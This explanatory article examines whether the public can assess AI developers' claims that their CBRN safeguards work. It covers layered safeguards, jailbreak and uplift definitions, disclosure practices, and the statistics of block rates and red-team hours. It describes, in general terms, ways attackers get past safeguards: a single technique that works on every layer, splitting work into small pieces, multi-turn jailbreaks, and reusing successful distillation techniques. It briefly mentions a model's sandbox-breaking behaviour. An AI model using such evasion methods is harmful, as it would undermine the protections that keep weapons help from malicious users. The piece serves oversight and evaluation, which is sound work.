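# Can the public assess AI companies' claims that their safeguards block weapons content?

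## What are weapons safeguards, and why does so much now rest on them?

Weapons safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop its models from helping users with weapons that can kill large numbers of people. The industry calls these weapons CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok need safeguards because they answer questions on almost any subject, and some of the knowledge used to make a vaccine is also used to make a biological weapon.

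Biology gets most of the attention. Developers publish a report on a model's tests and risks with the model, called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because OpenAI expects worse harm from a biological attack. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) leaves out radiological and nuclear tests because, according to xAI, governments already restrict the information and the materials.

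Until the spring of 2025, developers also said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. They no longer say this about their strongest models, and their claim that those models are safe to release now depends mostly on the safeguards.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for detailed laboratory help with a dangerous virus. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards meant to block such help in a product that can also browse the web and run code.

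One safeguard is built into the model itself through refusal training, in which the developer teaches it to turn down certain requests. OpenAI taught the agent to refuse every request for weaponization help and to withhold actionable detail on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The user in the example should get a refusal or textbook-level information.

OpenAI also surrounds the model with classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Two of them cover all of the agent's traffic. A fast one picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the answer as weaponization, high-risk dual use or low-risk dual use to decide whether the user may see it. The checks apply to the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so they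 can still block the answer to a request that seemed harmless. Products differ in what happens after a block. In Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, and the user gets that model's answer.

Some dangerous conversations may get past both layers, so developers also monitor usage afterward. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system in which an automated process flags suspicious usage and people, including CBRN specialists, read what it flags. No user is waiting for a reply, so this review can be slower and more thorough than a live classifier. Reviewers who confirm serious misuse can have the account closed. OpenAI also looks for banned users who return under another account, and in extreme cases it may notify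 the police.

Under vetted access, developers loosen the safeguards for professionals they have checked. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have an excellent reason to ask questions that a classifier blocks. Anthropic runs such a scheme for life scientists, and OpenAI said when it launched the agent that it was building one.

The case for stacking layers depends on the assumption, made by both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that nobody gets to a weapon from a single answer. The person would have to return to the model many times, over weeks or months in OpenAI's estimate, and each return gives some layer another chance to catch them. That seems right for someone who probes clumsily, but the argument is weaker for someone who has found one technique that works on both the model and the classifiers. Their repeated visits no longer carry a fresh risk of a block, so only the later review could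 catch them.

These safeguards do not prevent misuse of a stolen model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, points out that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can easily disable the safeguards. Developers therefore maintain separate security controls against theft.

### Jailbreaks, errors and uplift

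A harmless example helps define the terms. A school sets up a homework chatbot never to give the final answer to an exercise.

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, such as a way of asking that gets the chatbot to answer exercise 12. If it works on nearly every exercise in the book, it is a universal jailbreak. A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden request that the safeguards let through, with or without a jailbreak. For example, a pupil might type in exercise 7 word for word and get a solution. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguards block, such as a pupil asking what time the library closes. Uplift is how much better the pupils do with the chatbot than they would with the textbook and a search engine.

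Real false positives can be just as odd. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's essay, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped partway through a sentence that mentioned "biological monitoring", and he guessed that the genetically engineered characters in his setting had triggered the filter. Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question, knowingly accepting many false positives to lower the risk of a catastrophic miss.

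What a company has promised depends on whether its claim covers ordinary jailbreaks or only universal ones. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) that its measures target techniques that "consistently extract long chains" of weapons-related information. It says they are not meant to stop narrower jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. So neither a screenshot of one bad answer nor a single refusal is enough to show whether the claim is true.

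Uplift is measured against a baseline, and developers choose different ones. Google DeepMind defines its threshold relative to what an attacker could do without generative AI. It surveyed the experts who had tested Deep Think (eight internal, seven external), and they estimated "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Anthropic's test for Fable 5 is stricter, because it defines "significant uplift" as capabilities a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. Under Anthropic's definition, the same model provides less uplift once a rival releases an equally capable one with weak safeguards.

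### Two arguments for safety

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability, or because safeguards contain a capability it may have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls these "inability" and "red teamed" safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability case relies on tests of what the model can do, while a red teamed case relies on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards and the developer records how hard that was.

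Anthropic moved first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its own policy. It had released all its earlier models under Level 2, where the main protection against weapons requests was refusal training. Level 3 added real-time classifiers and wider monitoring. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 under Level 2, and a single system card contained the arguments for both decisions.

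In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* placed the o3 model below the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice with basic training. It predicted that upcoming models would reach that threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems described the standard that safeguards would then have to meet as "near perfection". OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July and treated it as High, then did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

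Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August with extra mitigations and an internal safety case. xAI published its Grok 4 model card on 20 August and announced topical filters against biological and chemical weapons work, citing the model's strong scores. The two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on a test of virology troubleshooting, where human experts averaged 22.1%.

Three of the four companies were careful not to say that the danger was proven. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence", and Google DeepMind could not "rule out" that Deep Think had reached its threshold. They could no longer show that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. But Stein-Perlman, who runs a site that scores AI companies on safety, argues that the companies' reports had never supported that claim, even when they were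 still making it.

OpenAI uses both arguments for its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It treats the model as High in biology and chemistry, after Astra scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four laboratory-skill tests, and so relies on safeguards to stop novices from using it to create known threats. The next level, "Critical", concerns helping experts create novel threats. OpenAI argues that Astra lacks this capability because it scored below the threshold for that level on all four tests. OpenAI describes those thresholds as preliminary, and it set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts.

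Anthropic states more plainly that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI accepts the general point that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to CBRN weapons, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a chapter on biological and chemical "capabilities and safeguards". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* makes reliance on safeguards part of the threshold itself, defining a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

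### Why the second argument is harder to check

Claims about capability are not easy to check either. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's tests of hands-on knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. An outsider with only the public model could measure the lower figure at best. But capability tests examine a model that changes fairly little, and developers can share the questions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all report scores on some version of the same virology test.

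A safeguard is a service that the company runs and keeps changing. Several weeks after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, produced new training data and retrained it. Accurate test results for the launch version then applied to a system that users no longer faced. Developers have good reason to update safeguards, since a fixed one would stay open to every jailbreak that anyone discovered. OpenAI keeps a team to patch jailbreaks, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected new ones. But each update can make earlier test results out of date, and the company knows when that happens before anyone else does.

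Users also can't see much of the service. They can see a refusal, but not whether a reviewer later read the conversation or how many accounts the company closed last month. Published robustness figures may cover only one layer. OpenAI ran Astra's main jailbreak evaluations on the model without its production classifiers. It says the full system is much harder to break, which is plausible, but the evaluations don't measure this. The usage policies for ChatGPT agent prohibit users from bypassing its protective measures, so outsiders can't simply test them.

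Attackers also adapt. A person who is blocked can try something else, whereas a virology question does not get harder after a model answers it correctly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that failing to break one's own safeguards is weak evidence when a bad actor "may put in much more effort". Their remedy is to give the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack. They also concede that although red-teaming can measure how difficult access is, researchers do not yet know how to turn that into an estimate of overall risk.

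Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies, considers misuse through a company's own service a relatively small problem that developers largely know how to handle. He worries more about stolen weights and about models that pursue their own goals. He may be right that developers know how to build the safeguards, but outsiders still depend largely on what a company chooses to publish to find out whether it has built them.

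### "Described only in aggregate"

Much of what companies publish about their safeguards is aggregate description, meaning totals, averages or general statements without the tests, definitions or breakdowns behind them. For example, OpenAI attributes its confidence in Astra's robustness partly to "our program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", and xAI concludes that its added safeguards "help models refuse almost all harmful requests".

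From the OpenAI phrase alone, a reader cannot tell who did the testing, how long it lasted, what counted as a success or how often testers succeeded. The card later gives some figures for automated attacks on the bare model. xAI supports its sentence with a small table, which lists the proportion of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered as 0.00 by default and at most 0.01 under jailbreak attempts. There were thousands of these requests, in six languages, covering crimes against people, property and society. The table combines them all in a single line, so a reader cannot see the result for weapons.

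A precise number can be an aggregate description too. Anthropic reports that its August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which measures how much less often the classifier interrupts people. The harmful content it misses matters more for weapons, but there Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and readers can't tell how often "generally" is.

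## What do developers publish about their safeguards, and why do they withhold the rest?

Developers describe the same safeguards at several levels of detail, and outsiders can read only some of these descriptions. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes a short summary of each Claude model, "distilled" from longer technical assessments. The system card gives more detail, as does Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on what the company redacts.

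OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra system card as a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, and says the full version contains details that attackers might use. OpenAI's leaders and its Safety Advisory Group relied on the full version when they decided that the safeguards were good enough for launch, but everyone else has to judge that decision from the summary.

### What the latest documents contain

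OpenAI's fairly detailed summary covers every layer from refusal training to account bans, including a newer kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to show the user the rest.

OpenAI publishes test results for several layers of its safeguards. It tested its model Astra without classifiers on biology prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming and real usage. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to the severe prompts and 0.970 for the dual-use ones. Against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models, it refused 98.2% of the severe biology requests, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in the sample) of 96.8% to 99.5%. OpenAI reports separately on its two-stage monitor, which it tested on borderline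 conversations from real traffic, cases from its own investigators and synthetic examples.

The same card includes a less favorable result from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization that tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The 82.9% and 99.8% figures could both be correct, because the two organizations used different prompts and may disagree about which requests should be refused. SecureBio has also pointed out that answers which aren't refusals vary a lot in how risky they are. But readers can't tell how much of the gap each of these factors explains.

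The card is vaguest about how well the complete system withstands a determined attacker, which matters most for a weapons claim. OpenAI's own red-teamers attacked the model and safeguards together, and one measured portion of the automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. For biology, OpenAI reports that old jailbreaks showed "no material regressions". The cyber results are more specific. Known jailbreaks produced no working exploits on a named benchmark, and new searches found some jailbreaks that OpenAI then mitigated, though it doesn't say how many.

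OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms. They had "grey-box" access, a partial view of the system's inner workings that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI judges seriousness by how much forbidden help a jailbreak obtains, and then by how much it degrades the model's abilities. It names the benchmark it uses to measure that degradation in cybersecurity but names none for biology. The chapter does not give the firms' names or the hours they spent.

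Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, but Fable is the widely available version and has stricter safeguards. In early testing across three Anthropic products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had made a larger cut in August but kept its blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but Help Net Security gives no figure for their robustness.

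Three outside organizations tested the underlying model before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit METR, and Frontier Design. Help Net Security mentions them in connection with unsafe behavior by the model itself, so their involvement is not evidence that anyone outside Anthropic tested the biology classifiers. Anthropic also wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", but that sentence ends a passage about cyber classifiers, and readers can learn little from it without knowing what Anthropic counts as critical.

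The table below compares these documents with older ones from Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The entries for those three companies concern 2025 models and are a poor guide to how they report now. The row on capability tests comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and compared the published tests of eight developers in late 2025. A dash means that the point is left open, and the company may have published something about it.

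| | Anthropic (2026 documents) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025) | xAI (Grok 4, 2025) | Meta (Llama 4, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the safeguards | Yes: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, bug bounty | Yes: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account enforcement, vetted access | Partly: monitoring, but not whether classifiers block answers | Partly: "filters", without a definition | – |
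| Gives a block rate | Only a change: about 40% fewer biology blocks | Yes, layer by layer, plus SecureBio's result | No | Only for all harmful requests combined | – |
| Describes the test set | – | Where the prompts came from | No | Languages and broad subjects | – |
| States testers' time and access | – | Access, and computing time for one part; no human hours | – | – | – |
| Reports jailbreaks found and fixed | No "critical severity" jailbreak found in Fable 5.1 | Some cyber jailbreaks, without a count | – | – | – |
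| Names outside testers | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, for the underlying model | SecureBio; not the four red-teaming firms | – | – | – |
| Publishes their findings | – | SecureBio's rates; one overall result for the four firms | – | No, according to Stein-Perlman | – |
| Describes its capability tests (late 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Benchmarks and scores | No scope or method |

Anthropic's list of safeguards comes from a risk report the company issued earlier in 2026. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

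### Two complaints from 2025

In July 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit FAR.AI, criticized most AI companies for testing their models either with or without safeguards and seldom reporting both. Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if the safeguards failed, while tests with them show whether they work. It found that OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had published only tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining "low-refusal". Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had written a single vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

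Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why knowledge and compliance should be tested together. They measured four models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the filters, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who tested only knowledge would have found these two models equally worrying, while one who tested only compliance would have grouped o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew much less. Bowen and colleagues used the mild questions as a stand-in for a proper knowledge test because they had no access to the models without safeguards.

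Stein-Perlman reviewed the safeguards themselves a month later. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that it worked, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had given almost no information. He was most skeptical of xAI because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, though he acknowledged that xAI might have intended its filters to be narrow.

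The complaint about one-sided testing fits today's leading companies less well than it did. OpenAI's Astra card includes capability scores alongside results for the safeguards. Anthropic has become much blunter than it was about Opus 4, writing in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Google DeepMind and xAI have also published newer reports. But the companies still rarely publish measured results, for weapons requests specifically, from tests in which skilled people attack the finished product.

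### How reviewers have graded disclosure

So far, the most careful grading of what developers publish concerns capability tests. STREAM is a checklist for reporting these tests, developed with experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the grading method, human experts' scores and the safeguards active during the test.

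*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored every criterion independently, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them.

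The scores varied, even within one report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic did so for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind for at most 5 of 19. Yet for 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one company had published at least part of the information required. No company met the other seven. None showed a sample question, fully explained how it had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion.

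Some of these omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder format, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more.

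STREAM does not cover red-teaming or studies that measure uplift in people. A company could therefore meet every criterion without publishing anything about whether its safeguards withstand an attack. The Future of Life Institute's comparison has the same gap because its entry on weapons, like STREAM, concerns capability tests. It does show how unequally companies reported those tests. The institute's page references for biological and chemical tests cover twelve pages of Anthropic's system card, five of OpenAI's, three of Google DeepMind's and one of xAI's. Meta said that experts had designed tests for Llama 4 but disclosed nothing about the tests' scope or method. The institute found no mention of such tests from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

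The two reviews disagree about whether Google DeepMind reported a comparison to human experts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found one in the model's card, but Reed and colleagues found none in the report they read. Google DeepMind may have revised the document, or the reviewers may have counted different things as a comparison. Reed and colleagues say that some subjective judgment was unavoidable.

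In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded the policies in which twelve companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks, rather than their test reports. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

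Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether a commitment existed on paper, not on its quality or whether the company kept it, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that two-thirds of its safeguards are missing. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their remarks on wording are more useful to someone trying to check a safeguard. Companies tended to promise to develop protective measures without specifying them in advance, and phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" left important decisions open, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise.

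Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a broader transparency index that also records companies' reasons for withholding information. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* assigns one point to each indicator and gives an example of an answer that would earn it. Anthropic scored on three of the first 17 indicators, which concern training data. For 10 of the 14 zeros, it said that some or all of the information was proprietary. The graders would have accepted a more specific reason in at least one case, awarding the point on payments to data suppliers if Anthropic had stated that its contracts forbade disclosure.

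### The case for withholding

The strongest reason for companies to keep parts of their safeguards private is that the details can help attackers, which is a better justification than calling them proprietary. OpenAI's testing supports this. Its red-teamers can read the internal safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, which users cannot see, and OpenAI says this access makes weaknesses easier to find. Publishing the policies would give everyone some of the same advantage.

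Secrecy probably delays attackers if a classifier is decent, though it won't protect a weak one. A classifier makes statistical judgments, some of which are bound to be wrong, and a person who knows exactly what it looks for can search for the errors more easily. A skeptic might answer that good security shouldn't depend on secrecy, since cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. But a classifier has no equivalent of the key, which protects a cipher even when its design is public.

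Test materials may also be dangerous. A realistic exam on making a biological weapon has to refer to the steps involved, and the answer key is even more dangerous. OpenAI built three detailed scenarios for testing its safeguards, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and it withholds the specifics for this reason. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they were trained on the answers.

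Companies also want to protect what they have paid to develop. A rival could copy a good classifier or learn from the data behind it. For the public, this is the weakest of the three arguments, since everyone would be safer if competitors copied effective safeguards. But a company that had to give away its best safeguards might spend less on developing new ones.

### Which details need secrecy?

These arguments apply much more strongly to some details than to others. An attacker could use a classifier's exact rules, its training examples and the score at which it blocks an answer. But a company can describe the rules in broad terms. For instance, OpenAI says that its monitor restricts help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments, a statement too general to help anyone get around the monitor.

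Working jailbreaks should also stay private, even after the developer fixes them, because variations may still succeed. OpenAI itself tests for such variations. But attackers learn nothing usable from the number of jailbreaks testers found, how serious they were or how many days the fix took. Those figures would show readers whether problems were becoming rarer and whether the company was fixing them faster.

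Developers have good reason to keep most test questions secret, but usually not to withhold a single example. Anthropic's Claude 4 report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning, which are very different skills. They suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. The remaining questions could still be used for testing.

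Publishing the number of testers, their hours or their level of access probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A statement such as "no universal jailbreak in 500 hours" could help attackers estimate how much effort they need, but a high number should discourage them, and a low one gives the public more reason to know. OpenAI already discloses how many firms it hired, what they could see and how much computing time part of the automated testing took, so adding the human hours would be a small step.

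Companies need to take more care when disclosing what counts as a successful jailbreak. They have good reason to withhold a full scoring guide, since it might reveal which steps toward a weapon experts consider hardest. But they can give a general definition without revealing those steps, by saying whether a tester had to obtain one forbidden fact, a complete answer to one question, or useful answers to most of a long list of questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether "no jailbreak found" reflects a very strong safeguard or a very demanding definition of success.

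Developers don't need to keep confidence intervals secret. OpenAI publishes them for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts but not for its biology refusal scores or for SecureBio's 82.9%. The width of the published intervals suggests that each category contained a few hundred prompts, and knowing this would not help an attacker.

Whether to publish results by model or by type of weapon is a harder question, because a low score may show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. OpenAI took that risk with its results on severe biology jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 98.2% of them, while the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused 81.3% and 73.0%. An attacker who saw these figures could decide to try Luna. Presumably OpenAI thought the risk acceptable because the models were tested without the classifiers that an attacker would also have to get past, and because a less capable model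 would give an attacker less help. A company that found a serious weakness in its finished system would have good reason to fix it before publishing the score.

Among its outside testers, OpenAI names SecureBio but not the four red-teaming firms, and its safeguards chapter doesn't explain why. The firms may have asked for privacy, or OpenAI may fear that thieves would target people who know how to break its models. But that fear would also apply to the other organizations that developers already name. Withholding a firm's name also means that poor work won't hurt its public reputation.

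A rough test of whether a company needs to keep a detail secret is whether a competitor already publishes it without obvious trouble. By that test, companies seem to withhold a lot out of habit or convenience. The test isn't conclusive, because a company might never learn that an attacker had used something it published.

### What developers can say in reply

One argument against publishing more figures is that they would confuse people. OpenAI warns that its older models' very low scores on the jailbreak prompts don't represent normal use, because the prompts were designed to beat those models. It also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because the policies, graders and data change between them. Both warnings are fair, and they are a reason to publish a description of the test with each figure.

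Developers can also argue that harmless details become dangerous in combination. Someone who had the broad rules, a few sample questions and the scores for each category might work out where a safeguard is weak. This worry seems reasonable for those items, but it is much less convincing for confidence intervals or the hours testers spent, which don't reveal weaknesses.

A third reply is that disclosure may not improve a company's conduct. When the Stanford researchers asked Anthropic about its licensed data, it argued that revealing the sources would not necessarily make its development more responsible. The argument also holds for safeguards, since a company with weak ones might publish a long report full of tables and a careful company might say little. But it gives outsiders no way to tell which companies are careful.

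The best defense of withholding material is that trusted people have seen it. OpenAI says it shared its three weapons scenarios with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation. Under STREAM, if a company leaves out a detail because it is sensitive, graders count the item as disclosed when third parties attest to it. OpenAI's safeguards chapter does not name the people who saw the scenarios or quote their verdict. A signed statement from one of them that the scenarios cover the most likely routes to a weapon would reveal nothing about the routes.

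## What can be inferred from an aggregate figure?

Companies keep much of the detail private, so outsiders usually have to reason from a headline figure, such as the share of harmful requests a system blocked, the hours testers spent without breaking it, the percentage improvement over an older version, or the number of users caught misusing it. Any of these figures can be accurate and still leave people unsure how hard it would be for a determined person to get sustained help with a weapon.

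### Two systems that both block 99%

A tester sends 10,000 forbidden requests to each of two hypothetical chatbots, Sieve and Fence. Each blocks 9,900, so both developers can truthfully advertise a 99% block rate. Sieve's misses are random, so any request has a 1% chance of getting through. Fence always fails against one particular technique and blocks everything else. The tester happened to use that technique in 100 requests.

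Suppose someone needs answers to 20 forbidden questions. With Sieve, they would need about 100 tries per question, or 2,000 requests in all, and Sieve would block roughly 1,980 of them. If the developer closed accounts after 50 blocks, this person would need about 40 accounts. Fence would block every request from someone who doesn't know the technique, but someone who does would get all 20 answers in 20 requests.

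So the argument that repeated visits expose an attacker works well for Sieve and hardly at all for Fence. The developers could show this difference by reporting a block rate for each technique. Sieve's rates would all be about 99%, while Fence's would all be 100% except for a single zero. Publishing only the average would hide the zero, even if the company didn't intend to.

The same uncertainty affects real figures, such as Astra's 98.2% refusal rate on severe biology jailbreak prompts. The prompts Astra didn't refuse could be scattered across the set, or most of them could use one technique that nearly always works.

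Sieve has its own weakness, which is that a patient person will eventually get something. The chance that it blocks 100 independent tries in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299. So the safeguard gives little protection against someone who needs only one answer, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

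Real tries aren't independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than if they were. A classifier that has flagged a dangerous topic will probably flag it again when the user changes a few words. In the extreme case, 100 rewordings have the same 1% chance of success as a single try.

A high block rate can make safeguards look more effective than they are, because people learn from their failures and can repeat whatever worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes an example unrelated to weapons. An AI lab wanted to extract Claude's private reasoning and train its own model on it, a practice known as distillation. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then took the few techniques that had succeeded and used them in a much larger operation.

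A block rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test. Suppose a test has 900 blunt requests, all of which the system blocks, and 100 subtle ones, of which it blocks 90. The block rate is 99%. If the developer adds another 1,000 blunt requests, the rate rises to 99.5% even though the system hasn't changed. The 90% rate on subtle requests would be more useful to know, since a skilled attacker is unlikely to be blunt.

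Anthropic saw this difference with an Iranian group that used Claude to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller pieces.

A block rate also depends on whether it counts messages or conversations. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. If a chatbot refuses four messages and answers the fifth, its block rate is 80% per message and 0% per conversation. Both rates are correct, but only the per-conversation rate matters to an attacker.

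Still, if the test requests resemble what ordinary people type, a high block rate means that a casual user who asks a dangerous question and gives up after a refusal will almost always fail to get an answer. Most people who ask are probably casual users of this kind, though the people who worry biosecurity experts most are not.

### "No universal jailbreak found in N hours"

Developers making a claim about determined attackers usually report a failed search. They typically say that skilled testers spent some number of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one.

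If a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so rates above 1% are hard to reconcile with it. In general, the bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3.

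Under the rule of three, a small test with no failures can establish only a loose upper bound on the failure rate. To bring that bound down to 0.1% at 95% confidence, a developer needs 3,000 trials without a failure, and to reach 0.01% it needs 30,000.

It's harder to say what counts as a trial. If ten people each spent 30 hours on a handful of ideas, their 300 hours of testing aren't 300 trials. If each tester counts as one trial, the exact bound is 26%, so the result would be compatible with a system that one in four similar testers could break in 30 hours. If the ten worked as a team and shared their ideas, there was arguably just one trial, and the result rules out only success rates above 95%.

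A more forgiving approach is to treat discoveries as events that occur at a steady rate per hour. After 1,000 hours without a discovery, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, which is a useful minimum estimate of the work involved. But if attackers around the world spent a combined 10,000 hours on the same system, the bound would still allow for up to 30 discoveries, and one might be enough because people can share a jailbreak.

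Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the tests. The result could be too pessimistic, because most would-be attackers are less skilled than professional red-teamers and know less about the safeguards. It could also be too optimistic, because someone may later invent a technique that no tester thought of, and the number of clean hours does not measure how well the system would resist it. The assumption also fails when the developer changes the system.

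Repairs made during testing can weaken the evidence further. Suppose testers worked for 1,000 hours and found three universal jailbreaks, the last at hour 900, and the developer fixed each one. The developer could truthfully announce that 1,000 hours of testing had left no known universal jailbreak. But the finished system has been tested for only 100 hours, so the upper bound on the discovery rate is one every 33 hours rather than one every 333. A reader would need to know when the last fix was made to distinguish this case from 1,000 hours of testing without a discovery.

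The result also depends heavily on how a company defines "universal." Suppose testers' best technique gets full answers to seven of ten forbidden questions and vague answers to the rest. A company that requires full answers to all ten can report no universal jailbreak, while one that requires full answers to "most" has to report one. Companies could also disagree about whether a technique that testers adjust for each question counts as a single technique.

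Companies' definitions differ enough that people can agree on what happened and still disagree on what it means. For example, a technique that extracts long chains of weapons information but badly degrades the model's abilities could meet Anthropic's 2025 standard and still rank as less serious under OpenAI's. In June 2026, a government and a developer came into conflict over a jailbreak.

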